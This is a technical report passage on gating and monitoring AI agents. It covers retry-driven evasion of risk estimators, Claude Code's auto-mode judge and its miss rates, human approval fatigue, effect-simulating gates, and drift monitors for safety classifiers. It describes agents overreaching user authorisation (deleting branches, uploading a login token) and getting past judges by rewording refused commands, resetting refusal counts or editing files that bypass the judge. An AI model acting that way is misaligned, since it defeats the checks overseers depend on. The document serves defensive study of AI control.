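| Commands proposed | Chance that at least one passes |
|---|---|
| 1 | 16% |
| 3 | 40% |
| 5 | 58% |
| 10 | 82% |
| 20 | 97% |

All of these commands should have been refused. Those that pass have an average estimated risk of about 2.5 per cent, so they look comfortably safe in the gate's log. Each rewording or new approach is another chance for the estimator to be wrong, though similar commands may share the same error, which makes the effect smaller. Repeating an identical command doesn't help the agent if the estimator always gives it the same score.

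James Smith and Robert Winkler described the underlying problem in 2006 and called it the optimizer's curse. Someone who always picks the option with the best estimate will be disappointed on average, even if each estimate is unbiased. *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse* (Ben-Haim, 2019) gives a short proof that also works for risks. The chosen option has the lowest estimated risk, so its estimate can't be higher than the estimate for the truly safest option, which on average equals that option's true risk. The chosen option's true risk is at least that high, so on average its estimate is too low or at best correct.

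If the options are equally good and the errors are independent and normal, the best-looking of three is overrated by 0.85 standard deviations on average, and the best-looking of ten by 1.54. An agent that drafted ten of the disk commands and submitted the one with the lowest estimate would therefore present a 4 per cent risk as about 2.5 per cent. The bias shrinks when the options really differ. Smith and Winkler (2007) kept this conclusion after fixing an error in their simulation in *Correction to "The Optimizer's Curse"*.

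*Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin, 2026) shows that the bias can be large even when the models are accurate, stable and well calibrated. In its sample of 55 papers on data-driven decisions from a leading management journal, all but two used an evaluation method prone to the bias.

Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, measured a similar effect in programming. They had language models write solutions until one passed a set of tests, then checked that solution with a more thorough set. The share of passing solutions that were wrong rose with the number of attempts, because the models solved the easy problems early, leaving the harder ones. If a wrong solution did four times as much harm as a right one did good, the best limit was five attempts or fewer for all four models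 they examined, even if the compute used by the attempts was ignored. A proposal that reaches a gate after many refusals likewise deserves more suspicion than a first one.

### Retry limits, memory and margins

The simplest remedy is to limit retries. *OSGuard* allows two, so the gate checks at most three proposals for each screen state. In the disk example, that would reduce the chance of a bad command passing from 97 to 40 per cent. *GuardianAgentBench* (2026) describes a design that permanently blocks a call once the agent has used up its retries, then alerts a human and provides the full history, including all earlier feedback.

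An agent can unintentionally get around a limit on refusals if the limit applies to each state separately. After three refusals, it might open another window and try again, which restarts the count. The gate therefore needs to track the agent's goal and count refusals across the whole episode. This may require a judge to recognize when two actions serve the same goal, because a deletion command and a script that deletes the same files look different.

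Designers also have to decide how much the agent should learn from a refusal. In *From Risk Classification to Action Plan Remediation* (2026), the agent receives feedback and either gives up or revises the action for the gate to check again. In *KAIJU* (2026), by contrast, the planner sees only that a step failed, so it can't learn the gate's criteria and rephrase a command to suit them. Explaining refusals clearly makes sense when the gate applies fixed rules, since the agent can pass only by complying. It is riskier when the gate relies on a judge, because the agent may reword the action without removing the harm.

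Engineers can also lower the threshold to allow for errors in the estimates. For a 5 per cent chance that any of 20 disk commands passes, the gate would have to refuse every command with an estimated risk above 1.2 per cent. It would then also refuse 42 per cent of commands whose true risk is an acceptable 1 per cent, compared with 2 per cent at the original threshold. With only three proposals, a threshold of 1.88 per cent would be enough, and the gate would refuse 19 per cent of those acceptable commands.

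Smith and Winkler's own remedy is to combine each estimate with what was known beforehand (the prior). Suppose the true risks of such commands average 4 per cent, with a standard deviation of one percentage point. Because the estimate and the prior are equally uncertain, an estimate of 2.4 per cent is best read as 3.2 per cent, halfway between the two figures, and the gate would refuse the command. If the prior is right, the correction holds however many commands the agent tries. Ben-Haim asks where the prior would come from. Past proposals are the obvious source, but they may understate the danger if they come from runs without a gate and the agent's retries are riskier than its first attempts.

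## Model-judged gates on coding agents, compared with human approval

A coding agent edits files and runs commands on a developer's computer. Most of its commands are harmless, but some delete work, publish private code or change live systems. Whether a command is acceptable often depends on what the user meant by a loosely worded request. Fixed rules can't determine what the user meant, so a person or a model has to judge those commands.

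The best documented judge of this kind in everyday use runs inside Claude Code, a coding agent made by the AI company Anthropic. Claude Code originally asked users for approval before running a command or changing a file. According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, published in March 2026, users approved 93 per cent of these requests. Anthropic was concerned about approval fatigue, in which people who get many requests stop reading them closely. Some users had switched the requests off.

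In auto mode, a model judge decides most of these approvals. Auto mode became the default for subscribers on individual and team plans in August 2026, and Anthropic's documentation page *Choose a permission mode* now lists it as the starting mode for interactive sessions in general.

Anthropic designed the gate around incidents inside the company. Agents had deleted branches (separate lines of work on the same code) from a shared server after misreading an instruction, uploaded an engineer's login token to an internal computing cluster, and tried to restructure a live database. In each case the agent was trying to help but went further than the user intended. Anthropic tuned the judge mainly to catch such overreach and honest mistakes.

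### How auto mode reaches a verdict

Each action goes through up to three tiers:

1. Actions that can't change anything, such as reading and searching files, go ahead at once. So do actions that the user has permitted by a standing rule, although auto mode suspends any rule broad enough to let the agent run whatever code it likes.
2. Edits to files inside the project folder also go ahead without a judge. Anthropic's reason is that developers can review them afterwards through version control, which records every change.
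3. The judge checks everything else, including shell commands (text instructions to the operating system), web requests and changes outside the project folder.

The judge, which was Claude Sonnet 4.6 in March 2026, works in two stages. In the first, it answers only yes or no, under instructions to block when in doubt. An allowed action runs, but if the judge blocks it, the same model gets the same input again and reasons step by step before giving the final verdict. Most actions pass the first stage, so the slower reasoning is seldom needed.

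The judge applies more than twenty default rules against actions such as irreversible deletion, sending internal data outside the company, switching off logs, and running code from untrusted sources. By October 2026, Anthropic had divided the rules into hard and soft ones. Nothing the user writes can override a hard rule, such as the ban on sending secrets or private code to outsiders. The user can override a soft rule by describing the exact action. For example, "force-push this branch" authorises the agent to overwrite the branch's shared history, but "clean up the repo" does not.

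The judge reads the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. Auto mode removes the agent's explanations so that they can't sway the judge's decision. It also removes the tools' outputs, because a web page or file may contain instructions planted by an attacker. This leaves out some useful facts. If the agent proposes to cancel "job abc123", the judge can't check whether the agent looked up that ID or invented it.

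Anthropic also tested the judge with other combinations of inputs. When it also read the agent's explanations and the tools' outputs, it became worse at catching overreach. When it read only the tool calls, it missed the fewest harmful actions but blocked actions that users had plainly asked for.

After a refusal, the agent receives the reason and an instruction to look for a safer approach. After three refusals in a row, or 20 in one session, auto mode stops the agent and prompts the user. If the agent is running unattended, auto mode ends the run.

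### The price of fewer needless blocks

Anthropic measured the judge on three sets of actions in March 2026:

| Test set | Measure | First stage alone | Both stages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 real tool calls by employees' agents | False blocks | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| 52 real overreaching actions | Misses | 6.6% | 17% |
| 1,000 synthetic attempts to leak data | Misses | 1.8% | 5.7% |

The second stage can only release actions that the first stage flagged. It released about 810 of the 850 acceptable calls that would otherwise have been blocked, but also about one in nine of the overreaching actions that the first stage had caught.

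If one call in 1,000 overreaches, then over 1,000 calls the second stage prevents about 81 needless blocks and lets through 0.1 more overreaching actions on average. The second stage is worth having if an overreaching action is less than about 780 times as bad as a needless block. Many coding mistakes would meet that condition, but the reactor's burst vessel would not, because it is 999 times as bad as a spoiled batch.

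The 17 per cent is nine out of 52 actions, so the 95 per cent confidence interval for the true miss rate on such actions is about 9 to 30 per cent. The 52 actions also came only from sessions in which an employee had refused the action or someone had flagged it later, so the sample excludes overreach that nobody noticed.

In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the judge correctly identified the danger that the command would delete something or overwrite history, but it wrongly treated consent to something related as consent to this action. For example, a user had asked the agent to "clean up the PR" (a pull request, which is a set of changes awaiting review), and the judge treated this as approval for a force-push that the user had never mentioned. Anthropic tried rewording the judge's instructions but found no wording that did more good than harm.

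The limit on refusals does little to prevent such misses. If an agent tried three different overreaching actions, and the gate missed each with an independent probability of 17 per cent, at least one would get through 43 per cent of the time. A needless stop is much less likely. At a false-block rate of 0.4 per cent, an agent would make about 5,000 acceptable calls before it had 20 mistaken refusals. In practice the mistakes cluster, because a judge that hasn't been told the company owns a server will refuse every call to it. In its documentation, Anthropic advises users who see such repeated refusals to add the server to a list of trusted destinations.

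In March, Anthropic concluded that auto mode was a substantial improvement for people who had switched off all approvals, but arguably a step backwards for people who carefully checked each action.

### A test with 1,053 people

By August, Anthropic had compared the judge directly with people, in a study described in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). A research vendor paid 1,053 professional testers to do coding work with the agent in an environment built for the study, and they approved the agent's commands as they went. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced the text of one approval request with a clearly dangerous command, which never ran, and recorded whether the tester approved it. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Auto mode's judge then evaluated the same commands.

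| | Gate blocked | Gate allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester blocked | 137 | 6 | 143 (13.6%) |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 (86.4%) |
| Total | 937 (89%) | 116 (11%) | 1,053 |

The gap is far too large to be due to chance. People also blocked fewer of the dangerous commands as requests accumulated, from about 17 per cent early in a session to about 5 per cent after 50 or more requests, while the gate's rate stayed the same.

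Adding the testers as a second check behind the gate would have raised the share of dangerous commands blocked only from 89.0 to 89.6 per cent. They stopped six of the 116 commands that the gate let through, or about 5 per cent, compared with about 15 per cent of those it caught. Some dangerous commands evidently look harmless to both people and models.

The artificial setting could have made the testers more or less careful than developers working on a real product. They had no code of their own to lose, which probably made them less careful. But they knew they were being evaluated, and each met a dangerous command within a single session. Developers may go weeks without seeing one, and may be even less alert than the testers when it comes.

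The decline from 17 to 5 per cent fits approval fatigue, but could also have arisen because testers who had already clicked through 50 requests were hastier from the start. To separate the two effects, the researchers would have had to place the dangerous command at a random point in each session, but Anthropic's article says only that the command came partway through.

The choice of commands matters more for the gate's score. Anthropic sells the product and chose to publish the result, and the article describes the commands only as clearly dangerous. If they resembled the cases in the judge's block rules, the 89 per cent would overstate how well the gate handles unfamiliar commands. The study also reports only misses. A tester who approves everything never blocks a good command, so a full comparison would need false-block rates for both the gate and the testers in the same sessions.

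Anthropic also found a difference in ordinary use, though the evidence there is weaker. It had a model grade the harm in sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety system had flagged, using only accounts that had agreed to share data. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested occurred in 6.3 per cent of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4 per cent of those in auto mode. But users chose their own mode, and those who kept manual approval may have been doing riskier work. The percentages also cover only flagged sessions, so if the safety system flags trivial problems more readily in auto mode, the share with serious harm will be lower there even if serious harm is just as common overall.

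Despite these results, Anthropic recommends that people review the agent's actions themselves when it makes high-stakes changes to live infrastructure. People in the study missed six out of seven dangerous commands, but they were approving a stream of mostly routine requests. The recommendation assumes a reviewer who knows the system and knows that this particular change matters. No study described here has measured how many dangerous commands such a reviewer would catch.

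### When the request is ambiguous

*Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested auto mode on actions that, unlike the obviously dangerous planted commands, were wrong only because of what they affected. The researchers wrote 128 routine maintenance requests to cancel computing jobs, delete stored files, delete old branches or restart services. Each request had a clear purpose, but many didn't specify exactly which items the user meant. For each one, the researchers listed which items the agent was allowed to change and which it had to leave alone.

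The agent took 253 actions that changed something, and 142 of them went beyond what the user had authorised:

| | Overreaching actions | Acceptable actions |
|---|---|---|
| Judge blocked | 27 | 22 |
| Judge allowed | 64 | 47 |
| Never reached the judge | 51 | 42 |
| Total | 142 | 111 |

The gate missed 115 of the 142 overreaching actions, or 81 per cent. The judge itself missed 64 of the 91 that reached it, or 70.3 per cent. It also blocked 22 of the 69 acceptable actions it judged, a false-block rate of 31.9 per cent. Changing the threshold alone would not fix both problems on these tasks.

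The 51 unjudged overreaching actions were edits to files inside the project folder, which the second tier lets through. In the test environment, some of those files held system state, such as the list of stored objects. When the agent couldn't find the usual command for deleting an object, it edited the list instead. It wasn't trying to avoid the judge. The designers had assumed that dangerous actions go through shell commands and that developers can review file edits later. Later review helps less when an edit takes effect during an unattended run.

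The judge's own errors have a different cause. Its decisions tended to depend on how broad a command was, and little on whether the user had authorised that target. It rarely flagged the deletion of a single branch belonging to a colleague, but it scrutinised commands that deleted several branches at once. When the targets belonged to live systems, the judge blocked more commands overall, so its misses fell from 88 to 75 per cent and its false blocks rose from 9 to 35 per cent. To do better, it would need information about who owns each item, which is in the tool outputs that auto mode withholds.

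The difference between this result and Anthropic's 17 per cent is too large to be due to chance. The 95 per cent interval for the 81 per cent figure runs from 74 to 87 per cent, well above the range consistent with Anthropic's 52 cases. The tests contain different kinds of actions. Somebody had noticed and objected to each of Anthropic's cases, and the August commands were clearly dangerous, whereas Ji and colleagues deliberately chose requests that left the limits of the user's permission unclear. Misreading consent was already the main cause of misses in March, and their benchmark consists largely of situations where that mistake is easy to make. They also counted actions that bypassed the judge.

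The two figures are not interchangeable. Ji and colleagues warn against applying their figure to everyday use, because it comes from four kinds of simulated task, with one run per request. A language model decided which actions overreached, although it agreed with human labels on 44 of 50 sampled cases. The results also reflect the product as it was in April 2026, and its rules have changed since. For instance, the default rules blocked the agent from pushing changes directly to a project's main branch in March but allowed it by October.

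The test didn't include people. The user who makes a request often knows which jobs or branches are theirs, so they might do much better than the judge on these cases if they read the command.

A judge's accuracy on single actions is also a poor predictor of how much safer it will make a whole task. In *OSGuard*, the best judge classified 79.9 per cent of 324 actions correctly. The researchers then added it to an agent that did 45 tasks on a desktop computer, each with a hidden hazard such as a file the agent might overwrite. Unsafe outcomes fell only from 17 tasks to 15, and the number completed safely didn't change. The judge did considerably worse on actions from these hazardous tasks than on the rest of the 324.

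Good results with a gate can also be due mostly to the agent's own behaviour. Anthropic commissioned the firm Trajectory Labs to test whether planted instructions could make agents harm their users. Against Anthropic's newest models, none of 720 attempts succeeded in auto mode and only 0.09 per cent succeeded without it, so the gate had little to prevent. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol followed planted instructions more often, and OpenAI's automatic reviewer cut successful attacks on it from 19.0 to 5.8 per cent.

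### Showing the judge what a command does

A judge that reads only the text of a command may lack the facts it needs, however well it reasons. Anthropic saw some evidence of this when the safety company Apollo Research attacked auto mode with synthetic examples. Anthropic responded mainly by giving the judge more context, such as whether a code repository was public and whether it held unsaved work. The miss rate fell from 12 to 7 per cent. On examples Anthropic had never seen, the judge caught about half the attacks it had missed before.

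*Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, October 2026) took this further with a gate called Caper, which runs each command before deciding on it. Its example is `make clean && make`, a standard command that deletes old build files and rebuilds a program. The files it deletes depend on a file in the project, so a judge that reads only the command cannot tell what will be lost. In one project it removes only temporary files, and in another it removes the source code and its entire history.

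Caper works as follows:

1. It takes a snapshot of the isolated container in which the agent works.
2. It runs the command there with the network switched off, and holds back the output.
3. It writes a short report of what happened: which files changed and how, which passwords or keys the command read, and which outside servers it tried to contact. The report is about 99 per cent smaller than the raw record.
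4. A judge compares these effects with the user's request.
5. If the judge allows the command, Caper keeps the changes and gives the agent the output. If not, it restores the snapshot and tells the agent why.

Wu and colleagues tested Caper on 682 tasks from SABER, a benchmark in which an ordinary request can lead to harm. They also built 102 tasks in which a tool named in the request secretly deletes or overwrites a file. Each has a safe twin with the same request and command but a harmless tool, so blocking a twin is a mistake.

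| Gate | Harm on SABER | Harm with hidden-danger tools | Safe twins blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 19.7% | 71.6% | – |
| Auto mode | 14.8% | 62.7% | 3.9% |
| Caper, inside Claude Code | 10.0% | 6.9% | 2.0% |
| Caper, on its own | 6.7% | 7.8% | 1.0% |

The fairest comparison is between auto mode and Caper inside Claude Code, because both used the same agent and the same judge model, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna. The auto mode row therefore doesn't measure the gate that Anthropic's customers use, but the comparison shows how much the judge improves when it is given the effects.

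Other versions of the gate show that the gain comes from observing a command's effects. Without the report, Caper's judge reduced harm with the hidden-danger tools to 17.6 per cent, but it blocked 61.8 per cent of the safe twins because it couldn't check what suspicious-looking commands did. When a model predicted the effects from the command and the files it mentioned, harm fell to 3.9 per cent, but the judge still blocked 61.8 per cent of the twins. With a report of the observed effects, it blocked 1 per cent. A weaker judge also blocked far fewer twins once it had the report, but harm rose from 25.5 to 33.3 per cent, so the report doesn't make up for poor judgement.

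The decision also has to be made outside the agent, before its changes take effect. Wu and colleagues compared Caper with YoloFS, which shows the agent a summary of its changes after each command and relies on the agent to undo any damage. The agent undid something in 66 of the 102 dangerous tasks, but 35.3 per cent of the 102 still ended in harm. On SABER, there was slightly more harm with YoloFS than with no gate, partly because nobody can take back a password once the agent has sent it.

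The results with hidden-danger tools probably overstate how well Caper works. The researchers built those tasks themselves, and the harm in every one is a change to a file, the kind of harm the report shows most clearly. On SABER, the improvement was smaller, and Caper lowered the share of tasks completed safely from 57.4 to 48.6 per cent. A single trial run can also miss effects that depend on the time or on chance. But Caper added little delay. The judge took about three seconds per command with or without the report, and the sandbox added half a second to each allowed command.

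The method needs a place where actions have no lasting consequences. A command that only changes local files can run there in full. For an email or a payment, Caper can show that the agent tried to contact a server, but not what the recipient would have done. Operators can't try out a coolant setting on a reactor without real consequences either, so the reactor's gate has to rely on predicted effects, as Black-Box Simplex does when it simulates each plan.

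### What a person needs to make a useful decision

Escalation helps only if the person who receives the request is likely to catch the problem. In the earlier example of an agent that pays invoices, a clerk who never made a mistake was worth consulting whenever the probability of fraud was between 0.0001 and 0.9. If the clerk instead catches 13.6 per cent of fraudulent payments, matching the testers' rate, asking is worthwhile only between about 0.0007 and 0.001. Below that range the gate should approve the payment, and above it the gate should refuse. HSE's one-in-ten failure rate is for well-designed plants, and a stream of approval requests is a much worse setting for human judgement.

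The number of requests is part of the problem. By August 2026, Claude Code users were approving 97 per cent of individual requests. Most of those requests were probably safe, so the figure alone doesn't prove inattention. But users rejected 39 per cent of the plans the agent proposed before starting work. Plans arrive less often and state what the agent intends to do, which makes them easier to think about. They also give people more to disagree with, so the comparison exaggerates the difference in attention.

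Many users reduce the number of approval prompts themselves. In June 2026, about half had written a standing rule that let some shell commands run without asking, and nearly all of those rules were broad enough to permit almost anything. A quarter of interactive sessions started with approvals switched off. An F-16 pilot predicted that pilots would likewise switch off Auto GCAS after a single false pull-up.

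A judge can cut the number of approval requests without removing the human reviewer. Suppose an agent makes 10,000 calls, of which ten overreach, and the judge has the error rates Anthropic measured in March. If the gate sent only the calls the judge refused to a person, they would review about 48 calls instead of 10,000, and one in six would be overreaching instead of one in a thousand. We could reasonably expect the person to review those 48 more carefully, although the August study didn't test this. They would never see the one or two overreaching calls that the judge missed.

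People may not have time to read even a modest share of an agent's work. Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026) found in *How employment is changing at Anthropic* that agents working interactively with the company's staff logged six hours for every hour an employee worked. Reading everything their agents produced would have taken even non-technical employees half the working week. Staff responded by building tools to monitor the agents, so they saw summaries of much of the work rather than the work itself.

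A person who has time may still not decide independently because of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's recommendation without weighing it properly. In *Who's Aligned to Whom?*, Herdagdelen, Joren and Tamkin gave 50 professional analysts a realistic statistical problem and an AI agent to work with. The agent was Claude Code, according to Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts' judgment calls* (2026). On four analytical choices and a final recommendation, each with two defensible options, a coin flip decided which option the agent would favour. The agent then made the best honest case for that option to the analysts, who didn't know about the coin flip.

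Participants followed the agent on 86 per cent of the analytical choices, compared with the 50 per cent expected if it had no influence. When asked to justify their choices, 77 per cent repeated the agent's arguments, and only 15 per cent mentioned the agent in any answer. More than half considered the final recommendation more their own than the agent's.

Both options in this trial were reasonable, so following the agent was not an error, and the trial can't show how often experts would accept a dangerous proposal. It does show that an expert's approval may add little information beyond the agent's preference, even when the expert sincerely regards the judgment as their own. Auto mode keeps the agent's arguments from its judge for this reason, but a user who receives an escalated request has usually been reading those arguments all session. An effects report like Caper's would give the user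 something to check the arguments against, though Wu and colleagues tested theirs only on models.

A coding agent can wait while its user thinks, so time is less of a constraint than it is for a hot reactor batch or a diving F-16. But operators with enough time may still find the work too tedious to continue, as Google's operators did with recommended cooling settings.

As a compromise, Claude Code's settings can reserve human approval for a few kinds of action named in advance. For example, a developer can require approval for every push to a shared repository, and auto mode will then prompt for it each time, regardless of its judge's verdict. By default, no mode automatically approves certain actions, such as deleting critical system folders. For sensitive work or unfamiliar code, Anthropic's documentation recommends manual mode, in which the user approves most actions. Unless the work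 is short or the developer has first limited what the agent can do, manual mode brings back the long series of requests that the testers handled so badly.

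## Detecting changed conditions and recalibrating

A gate's measured error rates apply to the conditions in which engineers measured them. If scale builds up on the reactor's coils, or a coding agent starts working for a new kind of customer, the gate keeps evaluating actions in the same way even if more of its decisions are wrong. Engineers therefore monitor for drift and adjust the gate when they find it.

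### Outside the limits, unfamiliar, or wrong

A monitor can check whether the system is inside its stated operating conditions, whether an input resembles the model's training data, or whether the model is likely to be wrong about that input. Engineers call an input unlike the training data "out-of-distribution" and one the model gets wrong "out-of-model-scope".

Hodge, Paterson and Habli (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems*, give the example of a traffic-sign detector in a car built for Europe. The detector could encounter a Chinese sign, which is outside the car's operating conditions, a rare European sign, which is within them but unfamiliar because it appears in only a few training images, or an ordinary sign that the model failed to learn. Checking the operating conditions would catch only the Chinese sign. A perfect check for unfamiliar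 data would also catch the rare sign, but would still miss the ordinary one.

An input can also fail a check when nothing is wrong. If the coolant is at 21 °C, one degree above its design range, the reactor is outside its operating conditions, but the gate's predictions may be almost as good as before. Hodge and colleagues point out that unfamiliar conditions aren't necessarily unsafe, although the safety case no longer gives any assurance.

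Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022), in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, measured how much unfamiliar inputs and model errors overlap. They mixed ordinary test images with unfamiliar ones, such as new kinds of object or blurred pictures, in 27 combinations, and ran two image classifiers on each. They knew which images were unfamiliar, so they could simulate a perfect detector that flagged all of those and no familiar ones. In most cases this detector still missed more than 7 per cent of the classifier's errors, because the classifier also got some familiar images wrong. The share depends on the mixture, but a monitor that detects unfamiliar data perfectly can still give a false impression of safety.

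Such a detector also rejects correct answers. In one example, brightening the images reduced a classifier's accuracy from 93.7 to 80.4 per cent. Rejecting every brightened image would discard about four correct answers for each wrong one. Guérin and colleagues also compared six real monitors and got different results when they scored them on detecting errors instead of unfamiliar images. They recommend judging monitors by the errors they catch.

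### Three monitors on a landing system

Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, combined all three checks on a model that finds the runway in images from a landing aircraft:

- The operating-condition monitor compares the aircraft's position and attitude with a permitted approach. For example, the aircraft must be within 3 nautical miles of the runway and rolled by no more than 10 degrees.
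- The familiarity monitor measures four properties of the image, including its brightness and the number of edges in it. It rejects the image if any of them is extreme compared with the training images.
- The error monitor reads the values in the model's last internal layer. It rejects the output if they fall outside the ranges recorded when the model was right.

The researchers tested the monitors on 2,212 simulated images. All figures in the table are percentages of these images:

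| Monitor | Wrong outputs rejected | Wrong outputs accepted | Correct outputs rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 20.2 | 0 |
| Operating conditions | 4.6 | 15.6 | 15.9 |
| Familiarity | 4.1 | 16.1 | 15.0 |
| Errors | 4.0 | 16.2 | 6.6 |
| All three | 9.7 | 10.5 | 31.1 |

Together the monitors stopped about half of the errors, and each caught some that the others missed. But they rejected 40.8 per cent of all images, and about three-quarters of those rejections were needless. The monitors stopped errors on 9.7 per cent of images, while rejecting the same number of images at random would have stopped errors on 8.2 per cent. The error rate among accepted images was still 17.7 per cent, down from 20.2 per cent. The error monitor was the most selective, and caught nearly twice as many errors as random rejection would have. Dario and colleagues conclude that the monitors reject too many good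 outputs for use in safety-critical systems.

The familiarity monitor was much more useful on corrupted images. With heavy noise, the model was wrong on 81.6 per cent of images. The familiarity monitor rejected every image, while the error monitor caught errors on only 4.7 per cent, probably because the noise disturbed the internal values it depends on. However, medium frosted blur raised the model's error rate to 38.6 per cent, and the familiarity monitor caught errors on only 6 per cent of images. Its four simple properties evidently miss some changes that matter.

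In its guidance, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency asks for monitoring of a model's input, output and internal representation of the situation. Valentin, Bruvik and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability for Learning Assurance of a Vision-Based Landing System*, built a monitor for the internal representation. They broke the model's internal values into 512 recurring features, many of which responded to runway edges, markings or the horizon. The monitor checks whether enough of 34 selected features are present. It distinguished images with a runway from images cropped to exclude it, with an AUC of 0.96. They call the method out-of-model-scope detection, but it checks for missing features rather than errors. The test doesn't show whether the monitor would detect that the model had misplaced a runway that is in view.

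### Comparing recent scores with a reference

Some drift is visible only across many inputs. One batch with warm coolant may be normal, but a month of them suggests that the water supply has changed. To notice this, a monitor can compare the gate's most recent scores with a reference set collected when the gate was working well. A common measure of the difference is the Kolmogorov–Smirnov (KS) statistic:

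```
D = largest value over x of
    | share of recent scores at or below x − share of reference scores at or below x |
```

Suppose 90 per cent of the reference scores are at or below 0.2, but only 60 per cent of the last 100 scores are. If this is the largest gap at any score, D is 0.30. D responds to any change in the distribution of scores, including a wider spread around the same average.

The reference stays frozen. If the monitor kept updating it, a slow change could enter the reference and never trigger an alarm. But ordinary traffic also changes over the months, and an old reference causes false alarms. *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers* (Leong, 2026) recommends a reference that moves forward with time for long deployments, which brings back some of the risk of missing slow drift.

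The monitor repeats the comparison after every new score, so a 5 per cent chance of a false alarm per comparison would be far too high. Over 100 independent comparisons, the chance of at least one false alarm would be 99.4 per cent. The real chance is lower because successive windows overlap, but it still grows with time. Leong therefore ran the monitor on 50 streams in which nothing had changed, recorded the largest D in each, and set the alarm threshold near the top of those values. This controls false alarms only over streams of about the same length.

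A sequential test can control them for as long as the monitor runs. One kind places imaginary bets that the scores have risen:

```
new wealth = old wealth × (1 + bet × (score − reference average))
```

The monitor starts with a wealth of 1 and must set each bet before the next score arrives. If the average score hasn't changed, the bets are fair, so the wealth has at most a 5 per cent chance of ever reaching 20, like the share price in Bengio and colleagues' comparison. With a reference average of 0.1 and a bet of 2, a score of 0.3 multiplies the wealth by 1.4, so nine such scores in a row would take it from 1 to above 20 and trigger the alarm.

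The guarantee assumes engineers know the true reference average. In Leong's simulations of 500-step streams, false-alarm rates were 0 to 0.8 per cent when the monitor had the true average and 1 to 4.5 per cent when it used an estimate from 500 scores. When both methods had the same reference scores, the KS monitor was also faster overall, with an average delay of 27.5 steps versus 35.7 for the betting test.

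### How quickly a monitor noticed changed prompts

Leong's main experiment used four safety classifiers, models that score how likely a prompt is to be harmful. Each of 800 runs began with 500 harmless prompts and then switched to a different source, such as paraphrased harmful prompts or prompts in Singlish, Singapore's colloquial English. A run counted as a success if the KS monitor raised its first alarm after the switch and raised none on a matching stream with no switch.

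By this measure, the monitor succeeded in 86.8 per cent of runs. It raised an alarm in every run, so the failures were all false alarms, either before the switch or on the unchanged stream. With a window of 100 scores, the average delay was 39.7 prompts. Averages for particular combinations ranged from about 24 to 94 prompts, and Llama Guard 3 on Singlish was the slowest.

A software agent that makes hundreds of calls a minute could produce 40 scores in seconds, but the reactor's gate would take 40 minutes. The Louisville vessel ruptured 18 minutes after its vent valve failed. This type of monitor can detect scale building up over weeks, but the gate needs direct measurements, such as pressure, to catch a sudden fault in time.

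The delay is also longer when only some of the inputs change. In a simulation, the KS monitor reliably raised an alarm only when at least 20 per cent of the inputs changed, and then took about 365 steps. CUSUM, an older method that adds up small deviations over time, detected a 4 per cent change after about 930 steps.

The 86.8 per cent figure doesn't measure how well the monitor detects lost accuracy. The switch usually replaced harmless prompts with harmful ones, so the scores would have changed even if the classifier had judged every prompt correctly. In one set of runs, the software cut long texts to 1,000 characters, which left only harmless filler in two-thirds of the supposedly harmful examples. The monitor still reacted to them because their scores differed from the reference.

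When Leong made harmless traffic more varied by mixing general questions with code, creative writing and longer conversations, the KS monitor's false-alarm rate rose from 4.3 to 23.4 per cent. Resetting the alarm level on representative traffic lowered the rate to 2.6 per cent. The test covered only one classifier and excluded every prompt that the classifier scored above 0.5, including 62 per cent of the creative ones. CUSUM's results on mixed traffic were contradictory, with a false-alarm rate that reached 100 per cent in one run and barely changed in another.

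### Why accuracy needs labels

Engineers can't tell from scores alone whether a gate has become less accurate. Suppose the reactor's gate uses only the temperature and the coolant flow, and 1 in 1,000 low-scoring proposals would overheat the batch. Scale then builds up on the coils and raises the share to 20 in 1,000. If the agent keeps proposing the same settings at the same temperatures, the gate's inputs and scores stay the same, so no test on those scores can detect the change, however much data it uses. Engineers need outcomes, or a new measurement such as how fast the coolant removes heat.

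They can reduce the number of outcomes they need with prediction-powered monitoring. Here people label a few cases, a second model labels many more, and the human labels correct the model's average error:

```
estimated error rate = model's estimate on unlabelled cases
                     + (true error rate − model's estimate) on labelled cases
```

Suppose the second model estimates that a judge is wrong on 6 per cent of 1,500 unlabelled actions. On another 100 actions, people find 9 errors and the model finds 5, so the model's estimate is about 4 percentage points too low. The corrected estimate is 6 + (9 − 5) = 10 per cent. The labelled actions must be a random sample of current traffic. The correction then removes the bias even if the model is poor, but a better model gives a more precise estimate.

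Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts*, added a sequential test to this estimate. Their monitor raises an alarm when there is strong statistical evidence that the average error since monitoring began has risen by more than a set limit. At each step it received one labelled case and 15 unlabelled ones. In an image-recognition test with gradually increasing noise, the error passed the limit at step 600. The monitor raised its alarm at about step 760, compared with step 800 for a monitor that used only the human labels. Monitors that use no human labels rely on assumptions about the deployed model that are hard to check, and the one in this test never raised an alarm.

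A delay of 160 steps is long, even though these results allowed up to a 25 per cent chance of ever raising a false alarm. A stricter limit would make the delay longer. Averaging over the whole history also slows detection. If a judge has an error rate of 5 per cent for 900 steps and then 25 per cent, its overall error rate takes another 300 steps to reach 10 per cent, even if someone labels every case correctly.

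Blocking an action also usually prevents anyone from seeing what it would have done, so someone has to review a sample of blocked actions as well as allowed ones. If one action in 1,000 is harmful, a reviewer who labels one random action per step will see a harmful one about every 1,000 steps. The reviewer can estimate the overall error rate from fairly few labels, but detecting a change in the miss rate takes far longer.

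### Reweighting old cases

Once engineers know that conditions have changed, they can collect new labelled cases and recalibrate the threshold. If they can't wait for new labels, they can use weighted conformal calibration, which reuses the old cases and gives more weight to those that resemble current inputs.

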